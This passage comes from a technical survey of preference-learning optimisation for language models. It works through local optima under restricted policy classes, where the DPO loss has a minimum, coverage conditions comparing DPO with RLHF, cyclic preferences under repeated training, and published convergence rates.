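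The restricted policy class explains only part of this collapse. In a fully valid bigram policy, the middle token must determine both of its neighbours, so the policy can produce at most three sequences and must lose the other six. But it can keep all three and remain 100% valid by drawing the first token at random and copying it twice. Sharing the probability among the three sequences in proportion to their reference probabilities gives a lower divergence than using only one, and therefore a higher J for every β. The further collapse from three sequences to (0,0,0) alone must therefore come from the training path, which ended at a local optimum or on a plateau.

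Dymetman's own check supports this. When he replaced the bigram policy with a full trigram model, which contains the filtered model, gradient ascent from the reference policy still collapsed at small β. Starting instead from a solution for a moderate β substantially reduced the collapse. He attributes the collapse to the steep early gradient towards validity, which moves the policy into a narrow region before it can spread out.

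### Shared parameters over several steps

When a problem has several steps, sharing parameters can create local optima in a second way. In *Revisiting Policy Gradients for Restricted Policy Classes*, DeWeese and Qu (2026) discuss a two-state problem from Jalaj Bhandari and Daniel Russo. At each step, an agent in the left or right state chooses to go left or right. The penalty is 2 for switching states, 1 for staying on the left and 0 for staying on the right. The policy must go right with the same probability θ in both states. The discount factor is 0.8, and the agent starts on the left with probability 0.6.

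The expected cost is 5.4 + 7.8θ − 12θ², which equals 1.2 for always going right (θ = 1) and 5.4 for always going left (θ = 0). It peaks at θ = 0.325, so gradient descent from any smaller θ ends at always going left, the worse policy. A policy that could use the state would not have this problem.

DeWeese and Qu attribute this local optimum to the gradient ignoring trajectories with more than one move to the right. Near θ = 0, a trajectory with one such move has a probability proportional to θ, and a trajectory with two has one proportional to θ², which contributes nothing to the derivative at θ = 0. The gradient therefore compares staying on the left only with going right once and coming straight back, which incurs a penalty of 4. It does not reflect the benefit of going right and staying there, because that takes at least two consecutive moves to the right.

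Their remedy is to sample a deterministic policy, here "always left" or "always right", and follow it for k steps before sampling again. The slope of the cost at θ = 0 is 7.8 for k = 1, 1.1 for k = 2 and −1.1 for k = 3, so the trap is gone at k = 3. They prove in general that, at any stationary point or boundary minimum of the k-step objective, the average cost of the sampled policies exceeds that of the best deterministic policy by at most

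8γ^k g_max/(1−γ),

where g_max is the largest cost of a single step. Projected gradient descent gets within this distance plus a term that shrinks as 1/T after T updates. The bound is loose. In the two-state problem it does not exclude the bad policy until k = 14.

The theorem requires the policy class to contain every mixture of its deterministic policies. The three-response softmax class does not meet this condition; if it did, training could move probability straight from A to C without passing through B. And when a whole response counts as one action, a longer evaluation has no later steps to include. With tokens as actions, the method would need a distribution over deterministic language models, which nobody can write down explicitly. DeWeese and Qu suggest diffusion models as a possible representation, but their experiments use small constructed problems. The result identifies one source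 of bad optima in token-by-token training but does not show how common they are.

### What overparameterisation might change

A network is overparameterised if it has many more parameters than its training data can determine. The extra B parameter above suggests that overparameterisation could remove local optima. For DPO, the gradient of the loss is a weighted sum of the pairs' margin gradients ∇m, and none of the weights is ever zero, so the sum can be zero only if these vectors are linearly dependent. In a model with 8 billion parameters, each margin gradient has 8 billion dimensions, so the gradients of 60,000 pairs can easily be linearly independent. If they stay independent throughout training, the DPO loss on that data set has no stationary points, and therefore no bad local minima.

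The same counting argument gives the opposite result for RLHF, because the objective depends on every response the policy might produce, and no network can adjust each of 10⁵¹⁰ possible responses independently. The argument also does not cover the DPO loss over an unlimited supply of prompts. Overparameterisation can make a finite preference set easy to fit without making the resulting policy good on other data.

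Even for the finite set, a transformer with enough parameters for independent gradients may not have them. Two labellers who disagree about the same pair produce exactly opposite gradients. Gradients can also become dependent partway through training, as in the earlier example z = 3w − w³, where the slope of the logit vanishes at w = 1. Proofs for wide networks usually avoid this by keeping the network nearly linear, as in the global result for PPO. No one has proved that a transformer stays in that regime during preference training, or that it avoids bad optima outside it.

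*Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (Feng and Pilanci, 2026) builds on a theorem that Mert Pilanci and Tolga Ergen published in 2020. The theorem covers networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through, trained with a penalty on large weights. If the hidden layer is wide enough, this non-convex training problem has the same optimal value as a convex one.

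The convex problem has a separate block of variables for each pattern of active and inactive units that the data allow. For n examples whose feature matrix has rank r, the number of patterns grows roughly as r(n/r)^r, which is 10²¹ for n = 1,000 and r = 10, so in practice people sample a subset of them. The theorem shows that convex optimisation can in principle find the best value of a wide two-layer network, but it does not cover gradient descent on a transformer.

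### What COALA gives up for convexity

Feng and Pilanci use this reformulation in a method called COALA. They freeze a pretrained language model, feed its internal features to a small two-layer ReLU network, and train that network in two stages. The first solves a sampled version of the convex problem with squared error. The second freezes the hidden layer and fits only the output weights w, by minimising

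E[log(1 + exp(−βs wᵀh + γ))],

where h is the output of the hidden layer, s is +1 or −1 according to the preference label, and γ is a target margin. This is logistic regression with fixed features. It is convex in w for the same reason that the DPO loss is convex for a log-linear policy.

Feng and Pilanci train on top of Llama-3.1-8B with a single consumer graphics card, and report using as little as 17.6% of DPO's computation. But the problem is convex because the language model is frozen. Their notation calls the trained object a policy, but they state that it models the probability that one response is preferred to another, not the distribution over text. In RLHF terms, COALA trains something close to a reward model. Its scores can rank candidate answers, but the frozen model gives each sequence the same probability as before.

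As in the three-response example, the unique best fit can be poor if no weighting of the fixed features reproduces the preferences. COALA guarantees the global minimum of a smaller problem, so its guarantee is not evidence that DPO on all the weights has no bad minima.

### Curvature of trained models

Measurements on real models can test some of this, but only locally. *Learning Where It Matters* estimates the largest and smallest Hessian eigenvalues of models trained with DPO, SimPO and GAPO, a SimPO-like loss that gives less weight to pairs whose margin falls sharply when the model's parameters change slightly. It uses the Lanczos algorithm, which finds extreme eigenvalues by repeatedly multiplying vectors by the Hessian, without building the full matrix. To save computation, it estimates the eigenvalues only for the output layer, and it averages them over batches from 1,000 training examples.

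| Training loss | Largest eigenvalue | Mean of the top five | Smallest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 149.6 | 103.4 | −143.1 |
| SimPO | 158.8 | 98.9 | −106.9 |
| GAPO | 145.1 | 94.9 | −81.4 |

All three spectra contain large positive and large negative eigenvalues. With the earlier layers held fixed, the logits are linear in the output weights, so for DPO and SimPO the negative curvature comes from the softmax normalisers of the rejected responses, as in the single-logit example.

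Fine-tuning normally stops long before the gradient reaches zero, so the negative eigenvalues in the table do not show that training ended at a saddle. Averaging the smallest eigenvalues over batches also exaggerates the negative curvature. The smallest eigenvalue of an average of matrices is never below the average of their smallest eigenvalues, so the curvature of the loss over the whole data set may be much less negative than the values in the table. The three losses also scale their margins differently, so differences between rows may not reflect differences in stability.

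### Interpolating between trained models

Another probe compares two trained models by following the straight line between their weights,

θ(α) = (1 − α)θ₁ + αθ₂,

and evaluating the models along it. If performance is never clearly worse than a straight line drawn between the two endpoint values, the models are linearly mode-connected. A drop below that line is a barrier. Some researchers count only drops below both endpoints, a stricter test that shows the line crossing a ridge of the loss. In the three-response example, J has a barrier even by the strict definition, since it falls to 0.48 between optima worth 0.93 and 1.20. The DPO loss is convex along the same line and cannot have one.

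A barrier rules out an easy straight path, but there may be a curved path around it, as there is in the three-response example once B has its own parameter. The absence of a barrier along one line in a space of billions of dimensions does not prove that the objective is convex or that training from another starting point would end in the same region.

In 2023, Alexandre Ramé and co-authors used this property in *Rewarded soups*. They fine-tuned copies of one model with reinforcement learning, each on a different reward, and averaged the weights. On each reward, the averaged models generally scored at least as well as the corresponding average of the fine-tuned models' scores. The copies all started from the same weights, which makes connectivity more likely.

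Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, compared models trained using GRPO without a KL penalty with models trained using evolution strategies (ES), which uses no gradients. At each iteration, ES creates 30 perturbed models by adding random noise to the weights, scores them, and moves the weights towards the perturbations that scored well. Both methods started from Qwen3-4B-Instruct and learned four tasks in sequence, including arithmetic puzzles and reading comprehension, from 200 prompts each.

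The ES models moved about 90 to 100 times as far from the starting weights as the GRPO models, in almost perpendicular directions. Yet at the three intermediate points that Hoy and colleagues tested, accuracy stayed close to or above the straight line between the endpoints. They explain this by random drift. Along directions that do not affect the reward, ES accumulates pure noise, and the expected squared distance after T iterations is

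a²Td/N,

with step size a, d parameters and N perturbations per iteration. For a = 0.00075, d = 4 × 10⁹, N = 30 and the 100 iterations of the first task, this predicts a distance of 87, and the measured distance was 87.3. After all four tasks the prediction is 173 and the measurement was 173.0.

Such agreement is strong evidence that the task reward is nearly flat in most directions around these models. It also makes the missing barrier less surprising, since most of the difference between the two solutions is noise that barely affects the reward. The flatness is specific to the trained tasks. Over the four tasks, the ES model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8%, while the GRPO model's rose to 78.3%. The experiment does not show that two runs that learned conflicting behaviours would also be connected.

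Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) compared six offline losses, including DPO, in *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics solutions from a stronger model, changing only low-rank additions to the attention weights. Supervised training gave nearly the same update whether it used all solutions, only correct ones, or solutions weighted by reward, with cosine similarities of about 0.97. The DPO update was 13 times smaller than these three and nearly perpendicular to them, with cosine similarities of about 0.06.

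They also report a sharp barrier between the reward-weighted model and the DPO model, with losses of 3.82, 7.06 and 8.64 along the second half of the line. But 8.64 is the loss of the DPO model itself, and the reward-weighted model's loss is 2.25, so the reported losses rise to that of the worse endpoint and never exceed it. If the three points are evenly spaced, linear interpolation between the endpoint losses would give 5.4, 7.0 and 8.6, so there is hardly a barrier by the looser definition either.

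The measure is also a poor guide to the DPO model's quality, because it is the cross-entropy of the bare final answer placed directly after the question, and the DPO model tends to write a long solution first. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the DPO model solved 93.5% and the other five solved 87% to 88%. The untrained model already solved 94.0%, so DPO may have done better mostly because it changed the model less. It used a tenth of the others' learning rate and trained on about 1,800 pairs, while they trained on about 75,000 solutions.

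Perpendicular updates are weak evidence that two models behave differently. In a control experiment from the same study, Nikolich and colleagues ran supervised training twice with different random seeds. At the learning rate used for DPO, the two updates had a cosine of only 0.07, and most of the difference between them came from the random initial values of the low-rank additions. Yet interpolating between runs with different seeds showed no barrier, and the loss at the midpoint was only 0.004 higher.

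## Where the DPO loss has its minimum

The DPO loss of a tabular policy is convex, but it may have no minimum, or infinitely many. Which case applies depends on which responses won, how consistently they won, and which ones nobody compared.

### Every pair compared, with noisy labels

Fix one prompt with K responses. Write s_i for the implicit reward of response i, P_ij for the probability that i beats j, and w_ij for the share of the data that compares i with j. The population loss is then

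L(s) = −Σ w_ij [P_ij log σ(s_i − s_j) + P_ji log σ(s_j − s_i)],

where the sum runs over all pairs. Suppose that every w_ij is positive and that every P_ij lies strictly between 0 and 1, so that every response sometimes loses to every other.

The loss then has a minimum, because it is continuous and grows without limit when the implicit rewards go to infinity in any way other than all shifting together. In every such case some gap s_i − s_j grows without limit, and the occasional wins of j over i add at least w_ij P_ji (s_i − s_j) to the loss.

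The minimum is also unique. The curvature of L along a direction v is

Σ w_ij σ(s_i − s_j) σ(s_j − s_i) (v_i − v_j)²,

which is zero only if all the v_i are equal. Such a common shift leaves the policy unchanged, so exactly one policy minimises the loss.

In their work on sampling, Chen and colleagues claim that the DPO loss has a unique minimum for any preference probabilities, as long as the data include every pair. But they prove only that the loss is strictly convex, which means it has at most one minimum and may have none. For example, log(1 + e^(−θ)) is strictly convex but keeps decreasing as θ grows. Noisy labels guarantee that a minimum exists.

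The location of the minimum has a simple description if both responses in each pair come independently from a sampling distribution μ. Setting the gradient to zero gives, for every i,

Σ_j μ_j σ(s_i − s_j) = Σ_j μ_j P_ij.

The right-hand side is the rate at which response i beats an opponent drawn from μ, and the left-hand side is the rate that the policy's implicit rewards predict. Since the left-hand side increases with s_i, DPO ranks responses by their average win rate against the sampled opponents.

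### Finite data and the graph of wins

Real data sets leave out most pairs of responses. In 1957, Lester Ford published the condition for a finite and unique minimum in the Bradley–Terry model. If an arrow runs from each response to every response it beat at least once, such a minimum exists exactly when the arrows lead from any response to any other, possibly through intermediate ones.

If the arrows do not connect all the responses in this way, the responses can be split into two groups such that no response in the lower group was ever preferred to one in the upper group. Raising all the implicit rewards in the upper group by the same amount leaves the comparisons within each group unchanged. If the data contain any comparison between the groups, the loss keeps decreasing however wide the gap becomes. If they contain none, the loss does not change with the gap, so any minimum it has is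 not unique.

Each recorded win of i over j limits how far s_j can rise above s_i before the loss exceeds any given value. If every response can be reached from every other by following the arrows, these limits add up along the paths to bound the gap between any two scores. The search for a minimum can then stay within a bounded region.

For example, if A beat B and B beat C, the loss has no minimum. Adding one win of C over A creates a minimum at zero margins, where the policy equals the reference. Even a finite minimum can be far from the reference. If A won three of four comparisons with B, the loss is lowest at a margin of log 3, or about 1.1. At β = 0.1, this margin multiplies the reference policy's odds of A over B by 3¹⁰, or 59,049.

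Preference data usually contain one label per pair, and most responses occur in only one pair. No other label or chain of labels then contradicts a pair's label, so the DPO loss of a tabular policy has no finite minimum. The loss of a log-linear policy can have one, because noisy labels on different pairs may push the same parameter in opposite directions. The loss still has no finite minimum if some direction u satisfies ⟨u, v⟩ ≥ 0 for the feature difference v of every pair and ⟨u, v⟩ > 0 for at least one. Such a direction always exists when there are as many independent features as pairs.

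### When one response always wins

Suppose every labeller prefers y to y′. The loss on this pair is log(1 + e^(−m)), which falls towards zero only as the margin m grows without limit. The probability of y′ therefore tends to zero relative to that of y, for any β. Azar and colleagues object that the KL penalty, which is supposed to keep the policy near the reference, has no effect on the limiting policy in this case.

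"A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences" traces the problem to the log-odds. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward of a response equals its average log-odds of winning, up to a constant. Raising a win probability from 0.99 to 0.999 therefore adds as much reward as raising it from 0.5 to 0.91, and the reward grows without bound as the probability approaches 1.

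The problem can arise even when people's preferences are not unanimous. If 80% of people prefer y, five labels will all favour y about 33% of the time, and a comparison with only one label will always appear unanimous.

Reward models minimise the same logistic loss, so their optimal reward gap is infinite too. Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF is less affected in practice because developers regularise the reward model, so it underfits. If the learned reward gap is 5, the optimal RLHF policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of y over y′ by a finite factor, exp(5/β). DPO has no separate reward model that could underfit in this way.

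IPO was their reply. It takes the win probability itself as the reward, which gives the optimum

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(p(y)/β),

where p(y) is the probability that y beats a response drawn from μ. Since p(y) never exceeds 1, the policy stays at a finite distance from the reference. If y always beats y′ and μ gives each of them probability ½, then p is 0.75 for y and 0.25 for y′. The log-ratio therefore changes by 1/(2β), which is the target in the IPO loss. From a uniform reference, y ends at 62% for β = 1 and at 99.3% for β = 0.1. Azar and colleagues prove that this optimum is unique if μ and π_ref give positive probability to the same responses (the IPO loss is quadratic in the logits).

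### A response that nobody compared

Noisy labels do not help with responses that are missing from the data. Suppose that the reference policy gives A, B and C probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, that β = 1, and that labellers compare only A and B, whose true rewards differ by 1. With unlimited comparisons, the DPO loss depends only on the ratio π(A)/π(B), and it is lowest when this ratio equals e. Every policy of the form

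(0.731s, 0.269s, 1 − s), with 0 < s ≤ 1,

therefore has the same minimal loss. The table shows four of these policies, with the RLHF objective J computed for rewards of 1, 0 and 0.

| Policy | π(A) | π(B) | π(C) | DPO loss | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never answers C | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0 | 0.582 | 0.40 |
| RLHF optimum | 0.644 | 0.237 | 0.119 | 0.582 | 0.52 |
| Gradient descent on tabular logits | 0.598 | 0.220 | 0.181 | 0.582 | 0.51 |
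| Mostly answers C | 0.073 | 0.027 | 0.900 | 0.582 | −1.08 |

Gradient descent from the reference raises the logit of A by ½, lowers that of B by ½ and leaves that of C unchanged. The starting point and the parameterisation determine which minimum training reaches. A tabular policy ends close to the RLHF optimum here, but a network can end elsewhere because updates to its shared weights also change the logit of C.

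RLHF also relies on extrapolation, because the comparisons contain no information about the reward of C. A reward model that gave C a score of 4.2 would fit the data perfectly, and RLHF would then produce the policy in the last row. RLHF has an advantage only if the reward model gives C a less extreme score.

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, by Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), presents the ambiguity as a theorem. The theorem states that every policy obtainable by fitting a reward model and then optimising it also minimises the DPO loss, but that some DPO minimisers cannot be obtained this way. The proof considers exact optima, not actual PPO runs. Its counterexample has a single comparison, in which y₁ is preferred to y₂, and a reference policy that gives y₃ probability zero. A policy that gives y₁, y₂ and y₃ probabilities of 0.1, 0 and 0.9 minimises the DPO loss, but RLHF can never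 produce y₃.

The counterexample works only because the reference policy gives some response zero probability. If the reference policy gives every response positive probability, any DPO minimiser with finite logits is also the RLHF optimum for its own implicit reward, and that reward fits the comparisons equally well. A softmax never outputs an exact zero, so the theorem alone does not distinguish the two methods for language models.

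Xu and colleagues also ran a small test with eight prompts and eight responses, in which the best response to each prompt was the one with the same index. They modelled the policy and the reward with small neural networks and generated random preferences that covered only some of the pairs. DPO raised the probability of some uncovered responses above their probability under the reference policy, in one case from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also gave some uncovered responses high scores, but PPO kept their probabilities low and found the optimal policy. Xu and colleagues credit the KL penalty, which PPO applies to the responses it samples, including those absent from the preference data. The test shows that DPO can make uncovered responses more likely in a trained network, but not how often this happens in a language model.

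Shared parameters can also remove the ambiguity. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with a log-linear policy and three responses, whose features are (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1). The policy depends only on the difference between its two parameters, so comparing the first two responses also fixes the relative probability of the third. If labellers' preferences imply that the second response's reward is 1 higher than the first's, DPO makes the third's 1 higher than the second's. This is right if the true reward is linear in the features, but may be badly wrong otherwise.

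### Global and local coverage

Song and colleagues prove how much coverage DPO and RLHF need. They assume that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model with a bounded reward, and that the reference policy generates both responses in each pair. They call coverage global if a single constant C bounds the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) for every policy and every response. With global coverage, if the implicit reward has mean squared error ε under the reference policy, the DPO policy's objective J is below the optimum by at most a constant multiple of C√ε.

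Without global coverage, DPO has no guarantee. Suppose the reference policy produces only y₁ and y₂, and DPO underestimates both rewards by 0.1, measured on the scale where Z = 1. The mean squared error is only 0.01, but the probabilities of y₁ and y₂ now add up to exp(−0.1/β). At β = 0.1 this is 0.37, so the remaining 0.63 can go to y₃, which the reference policy never produces. If it does, the KL divergence is infinite and J is −∞. Song and colleagues prove that IPO can fail in a similar way.

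Local coverage is enough for RLHF. The ratio has to be bounded only for policies whose KL divergence from the reference is at most 2R′/β, where R′ is the largest absolute value the learned reward can take. The RLHF optimum always falls within this limit. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the DPO counterexample would also apply to RLHF if the reward model were unbounded. They defend the bound by noting that practitioners clip or normalise rewards, whereas DPO's implicit reward has no comparable standard limit.

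Neither guarantee is very informative about a real language model. A policy may always give the same response, so C must be at least 1 divided by the smallest reference probability. With 10⁵¹⁰ possible responses, C is at least 10⁵¹⁰. For RLHF, the closed form of the optimum limits the ratio to exp(2R′/β), which is about 4.9 × 10⁸ for R′ = 1 and β = 0.1. This limit doesn't depend on the number of responses, but the bound, ignoring constants, is still below 1 only if the reward error is below about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. The theorems identify a real difference between the methods but don't show how large it is in practice.

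Song and colleagues proposed a remedy, hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), which adds a KL penalty to DPO, computed on responses sampled from the current policy. In a 2024 test on summarisation with Pythia-2.8B, HyPO's divergence from the reference policy was 49, compared with 69 for DPO. GPT-4 preferred HyPO's summaries to human-written ones 50.5% of the time, and DPO's 44.4% of the time.

### Optima that almost never give the preferred response

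The ambiguity about uncovered responses and the infinite margins occur together when pairs are isolated and labels are unanimous. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) assume that no response occurs in more than one pair and that every response has its own parameter. Under these assumptions, a policy minimises the DPO loss in the limit exactly when every rejected response has probability zero and every preferred response has positive probability. A policy can therefore meet this condition while giving each preferred response a probability of one in a billion and putting the rest on text that appears nowhere in the data. Fisch and colleagues note that β can affect how fast the optimiser approaches such a policy, but not which policy it approaches.

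The result describes the set of optima, but gradient descent on a tabular policy does not reach the bad ones. It raises the logits of the preferred responses without bound and does not change those of unseen responses, so in the limit the preferred responses receive all the probability. The bad optima become reachable when responses share parameters.

Fisch and colleagues show this with a bag-of-words policy, which draws every token independently from one distribution. Suppose the vocabulary is a, b and c, and the response "a b" is preferred to "a c". Training raises the logit of b, lowers that of c by the same amount and leaves that of a unchanged. Starting from a uniform distribution, the probability of "a b" rises from 0.11 to about 0.16 and then falls towards zero. Meanwhile, the probability of "b b", which is not in the preference data, approaches 1.

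One of their remedies is to train the policy to reproduce the reward differences of a separate reward model, which are finite. Another is to add γ KL(π_ref‖π) to the DPO loss. For a tabular policy whose reference gives every response positive probability, this penalty grows without limit as any probability approaches zero. It is also strictly convex in the logits, except that adding the same constant to all of them leaves it unchanged. Apart from that shift, the combined loss therefore has exactly one minimum, and it lies at finite logits.

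In the example with A, B and C, this penalty keeps C at exactly its reference probability of 0.2 for every positive γ, because the slope of the penalty in the logit of C is γ(π(C) − 0.2) and the slope of the DPO loss in that logit is zero. A small HyPO penalty would put C at about 0.218, and RLHF with equal rewards for B and C puts it at 0.119. These values differ because the data do not determine the probability of C, so it depends on the form of the regulariser.

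### Preferences that no reward can reproduce

So far we have assumed that the true preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. If they do not, noisy labels on every pair still give the DPO loss a finite and unique minimum, but no policy reproduces all the preferences.

Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, measure the mismatch with a quantity that they call triangle-curl. Let f(y, y′) be the log-odds that y beats y′. For three responses, the sum

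f(y₁, y₂) + f(y₂, y₃) + f(y₃, y₁)

is zero whenever f is a difference of rewards, because every reward then appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Triangle-curl is the average square of this sum over random triples, and it is zero exactly when the preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model.

Many consistent rankings have positive triangle-curl, as cycles do. Suppose that A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 73% of the time. Each pair has log-odds of 1, so the triangle-curl is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. To fit the first two rates, the Bradley–Terry model would need A to beat C 88% of the time. With uniform sampling, the DPO minimum is a compromise that predicts 66% for the two neighbouring pairs and 80% for A against C.

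Wills and colleagues prove that the lowest loss DPO can reach exceeds the lowest loss of an unrestricted predictor by at most 1/24 of the triangle-curl, plus a term for the limits of the model class. Larger ReLU networks can make that term as small as desired but do not change the triangle-curl. If all true and predicted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ, the excess is also at least δ²/6 times the triangle-curl.

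In the example, the triangle-curl is 0.222, since two ninths of random triples contain three different responses. With δ = 0.2, the excess loss is 0.0074, which lies between the bounds of 0.0015 and 0.0093. DPO still orders all three pairs correctly, so excess loss does not necessarily mean wrong rankings. The analysis excludes deterministic preferences, whose log-odds are infinite.

### How sampling moves the optimum

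When preferences do not follow the Bradley–Terry model, the location of the DPO loss's minimum depends on which pairs the data contain. Chen and colleagues prove that the DPO optimum is the same for every sampling distribution that includes all responses if and only if the preferences follow that model. Collecting more data from the same distribution does not remove this dependence.

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 73% of the time, with a uniform reference policy and β = 0.1. If all three responses are equally common in the data, the optimal policy is uniform. If A makes up half of the sampled responses and B and C a quarter each, the optimal policy favours C because it beats the most common opponent, and answers C 90% of the time, A 9% and B 1%.

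A response that beats every other in direct comparison can also fail to rank first. Suppose that A beats B and C 55% of the time each, and that B beats C 95% of the time. Against an opponent drawn uniformly from all three, counting a comparison with itself as half a win, A wins 53% of the time and B wins 63%, so B ranks first. Chen and colleagues prove for IPO that no fixed sampling distribution always ranks a response like A first, although for any given set of preferences some distribution does. The same is true of DPO's implicit rewards, because both methods rank responses by their win rate against the sampling distribution μ.

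### Repeated training

Developers often train in rounds, sampling new responses from the latest policy and sometimes updating the reference policy. Chen and colleagues model the reference for the next round as proportional to π_t^α π_ref^(1−α), where π_t is the latest policy. In their model, a share λ of the sampled responses comes from π_t and the rest from a fixed distribution.

If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and every round reaches the exact optimum, sampling has no effect, and each round adds r/β to the log-probabilities, up to normalisation. With α = 1 these additions accumulate, so t rounds give the same policy as a single round with β/t, and the policy collapses onto the best response as t grows. With α < 1 the policy converges to the optimum for a penalty weight of β(1 − α), so setting α = 0.9 eventually has the same effect as dividing β by ten. Chen and colleagues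 prove a similar collapse for IPO under a broader class of consistent rankings.

Cyclic preferences can prevent convergence altogether. For a three-way cycle with win probabilities of ½ + a, a uniform fixed reference and a uniform fixed sampler, the uniform policy is unstable under repeated DPO if

α² + 16a²λ²/(3β²) > 1.

The policy then keeps cycling through the three responses, because each round shifts it towards the response that beats the current favourite. With 73% win rates, β = 0.1 and a fixed reference (α = 0), the cycling occurs once the latest policy supplies more than about 19% of the sampled responses. With α = 1, it occurs for every β and every positive λ.

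Chen and colleagues also give a condition that guarantees convergence, but it requires λ/β to be smaller than a multiple of the squared probability of the least-sampled response. For a language model, only a negligible λ could meet this condition.

They simulated repeated IPO on sets of four responses from HelpSteer, a data set of human ratings, computing each policy exactly instead of training a language model. Raising α or λ/β increased oscillation in the 118 cyclic cases and concentrated the policy in the 4,924 cases with a consistent ranking. They created the preferences by comparing each pair of responses on one randomly chosen attribute, such as helpfulness or correctness, which can produce cycles that no individual rater holds. The counts therefore do not show how common cyclic preferences are among people.

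## How fast DPO converges

When the DPO loss of a log-linear policy has a finite minimum, gradient descent converges to it linearly. The rate depends on how evenly the preference pairs cover the features and on how large the margins become during training, and β affects it only through the step size.

### The linear rate for log-linear policies

Suppose that the reference policy is itself log-linear, with parameters θ_ref. The margin of pair i is then β⟨θ − θ_ref, v_i⟩, where v_i is the difference between the features of its two responses. Substituting φ = β(θ − θ_ref) turns the margin into ⟨φ, v_i⟩, which no longer contains β. A gradient step of size η on θ becomes

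φ ← φ − ηβ² ∇L(φ),

so η and β affect training only through the product ηβ².

In terms of φ, each pair contributes σ(m)σ(−m)vvᵀ to the Hessian, and σ(m)σ(−m) is at most ¼. Let λ_max and λ_min be the largest and the smallest non-zero eigenvalues of the average of vvᵀ over all pairs. No curvature exceeds λ_max/4, so ηβ² = 4/λ_max is a safe choice. With this step size, gradient descent never moves away from a minimum, and all margins stay below some size M. The curvature is then at least σ(M)σ(−M)λ_min in every direction that changes a margin. This lower bound implies the Łojasiewicz inequality, and each step therefore multiplies the excess loss by at most

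1 − 4σ(M)σ(−M) · λ_min/λ_max.

The factor 4σ(M)σ(−M) falls from 0.79 at M = 1 to 0.027 at M = 5. Nearly unanimous labels weaken the guarantee because they increase the optimal margins.

In the earlier example with two responses and β = 0.1, the curvature of the DPO loss in the logit difference z never exceeds β²/4, which allows a step size of 400. One such step moves z from −10 to 8.5, close to the optimum at 10. With a step size of 1, DPO takes about 300 steps to move z from −10 to 0 and another 310 to reach 5. Policy gradient on the RLHF objective took 11,600 and 265 steps over the same two intervals.

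Halving β makes training take four times as long unless the step size is made four times as large, because the logits have to move twice as far to produce a given margin and the gradient is half as large. Adam's rescaling largely removes the effect of the smaller gradient, but the logits still have to move farther, so a smaller β still requires more steps or a higher learning rate.

### Published rates for DPO and RLHF

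Alongside its statistical bounds, *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* gives optimisation rates for both methods. For DPO on n pairs with a log-linear policy, it uses gradient descent with a step size of order 1/β² and projects the parameters back into a ball after each step. The stated bound on the squared parameter error, measured along the feature differences in the data, is of order

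(1/β)(1 − β/n)^t

after t steps. This would make convergence slower for small β even with a suitable step size, but the proof does not support it. The constants in the appendix give a Łojasiewicz constant proportional to β/n and a maximum curvature proportional to β², and their ratio is proportional to 1/(βn). The β in the first constant should be β², as the line before it has it, and with that correction β cancels except inside exponential factors.

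The proof also assumes that the squared length of a sum of gradients is at least the sum of their squared lengths. This is false when the gradients of different pairs oppose each other. As stated, the lemma implies that the gradient never vanishes inside the ball, but contradictory labels can create a minimum there. The argument with λ_min avoids this mistake and still gives a linear rate, though not the specific factor 1 − β/n.

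For RLHF, the reward model converges at a stated rate of (1 − 1/n)^t. The policy then converges at a rate of order (1/β)e^(−t) under a version of natural policy gradient that multiplies the gradient by the inverse of ΨΨᵀ, where the columns of Ψ are the features of every response to every training prompt. The theorem requires these columns to be linearly independent, so the policy needs at least as many parameters as there are prompt-response pairs, which is more than 10⁵¹⁰ for responses of 100 tokens.

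The inverse of ΨΨᵀ corrects for the features but not for the policy's probabilities. With one free logit per response, the update is simply ordinary gradient ascent, and its speed still depends on the probability of the least likely response. The full statement in the appendix accordingly has e^(−C(t−1)) in place of e^(−t), with

C = (1/Y) exp(−1/β − 4(B + 1/β)√Y),

where Y is the number of responses and B bounds the length of the initial parameter vector. For two responses and β = 0.1, C is below 10⁻²⁹. Both methods thus have linear rates on paper, but comparing the simplified formulas says little about which one trains faster.

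### How the DPO gradient saturates

The linear rate requires a finite minimum, which the loss on an isolated pair with unanimous labels does not have. The gradient weight σ(−m) of such a pair shrinks towards zero. For a log-linear policy trained with very small steps from m = 0, the margin after time t satisfies

e^m + m = 1 + ct, with c = β²‖v‖².

Reaching a margin of 5 takes 152/c units of time, and reaching 10 takes about 22,000/c. The margin grows like log t and the loss falls like 1/t. This slowdown affects pairs that the policy already ranks correctly by a wide margin, while those it ranks wrongly by a wide margin keep a weight close to 1.

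In a network, a smaller σ(−m) does not always mean a smaller gradient, because the gradient of a pair also contains ∇m. Qu and colleagues measured the gradient norm before clipping in a DPO run. It averaged 30 over the first 83 steps and 90 over the remaining steps, although σ(−m) was falling.

They nevertheless treat the fall in σ(−m) as a problem. Their method, LSC-DPO, lowers β when a batch's average margin exceeds a target and raises it when the margin falls short. They tested it with Llama-3-8B on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. LSC-DPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 22.7%, compared with 19.2% for DPO and 20.3% for the best fixed schedule for β.

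A stronger gradient is unlikely to explain the gain. The gradient with respect to the log-ratios weights each pair by βσ(−m), where m is the margin. Lowering β shrinks the first factor and raises the second, and their product falls for margins between 0 and about 1.28. The average σ(m)σ(−m) in the DPO run corresponds to a margin of about 0.46, which is within that range, and the gradient norm was lower under LSC-DPO, at 73. The gain may instead come from the smaller β, which lets the policy move further from the reference policy.

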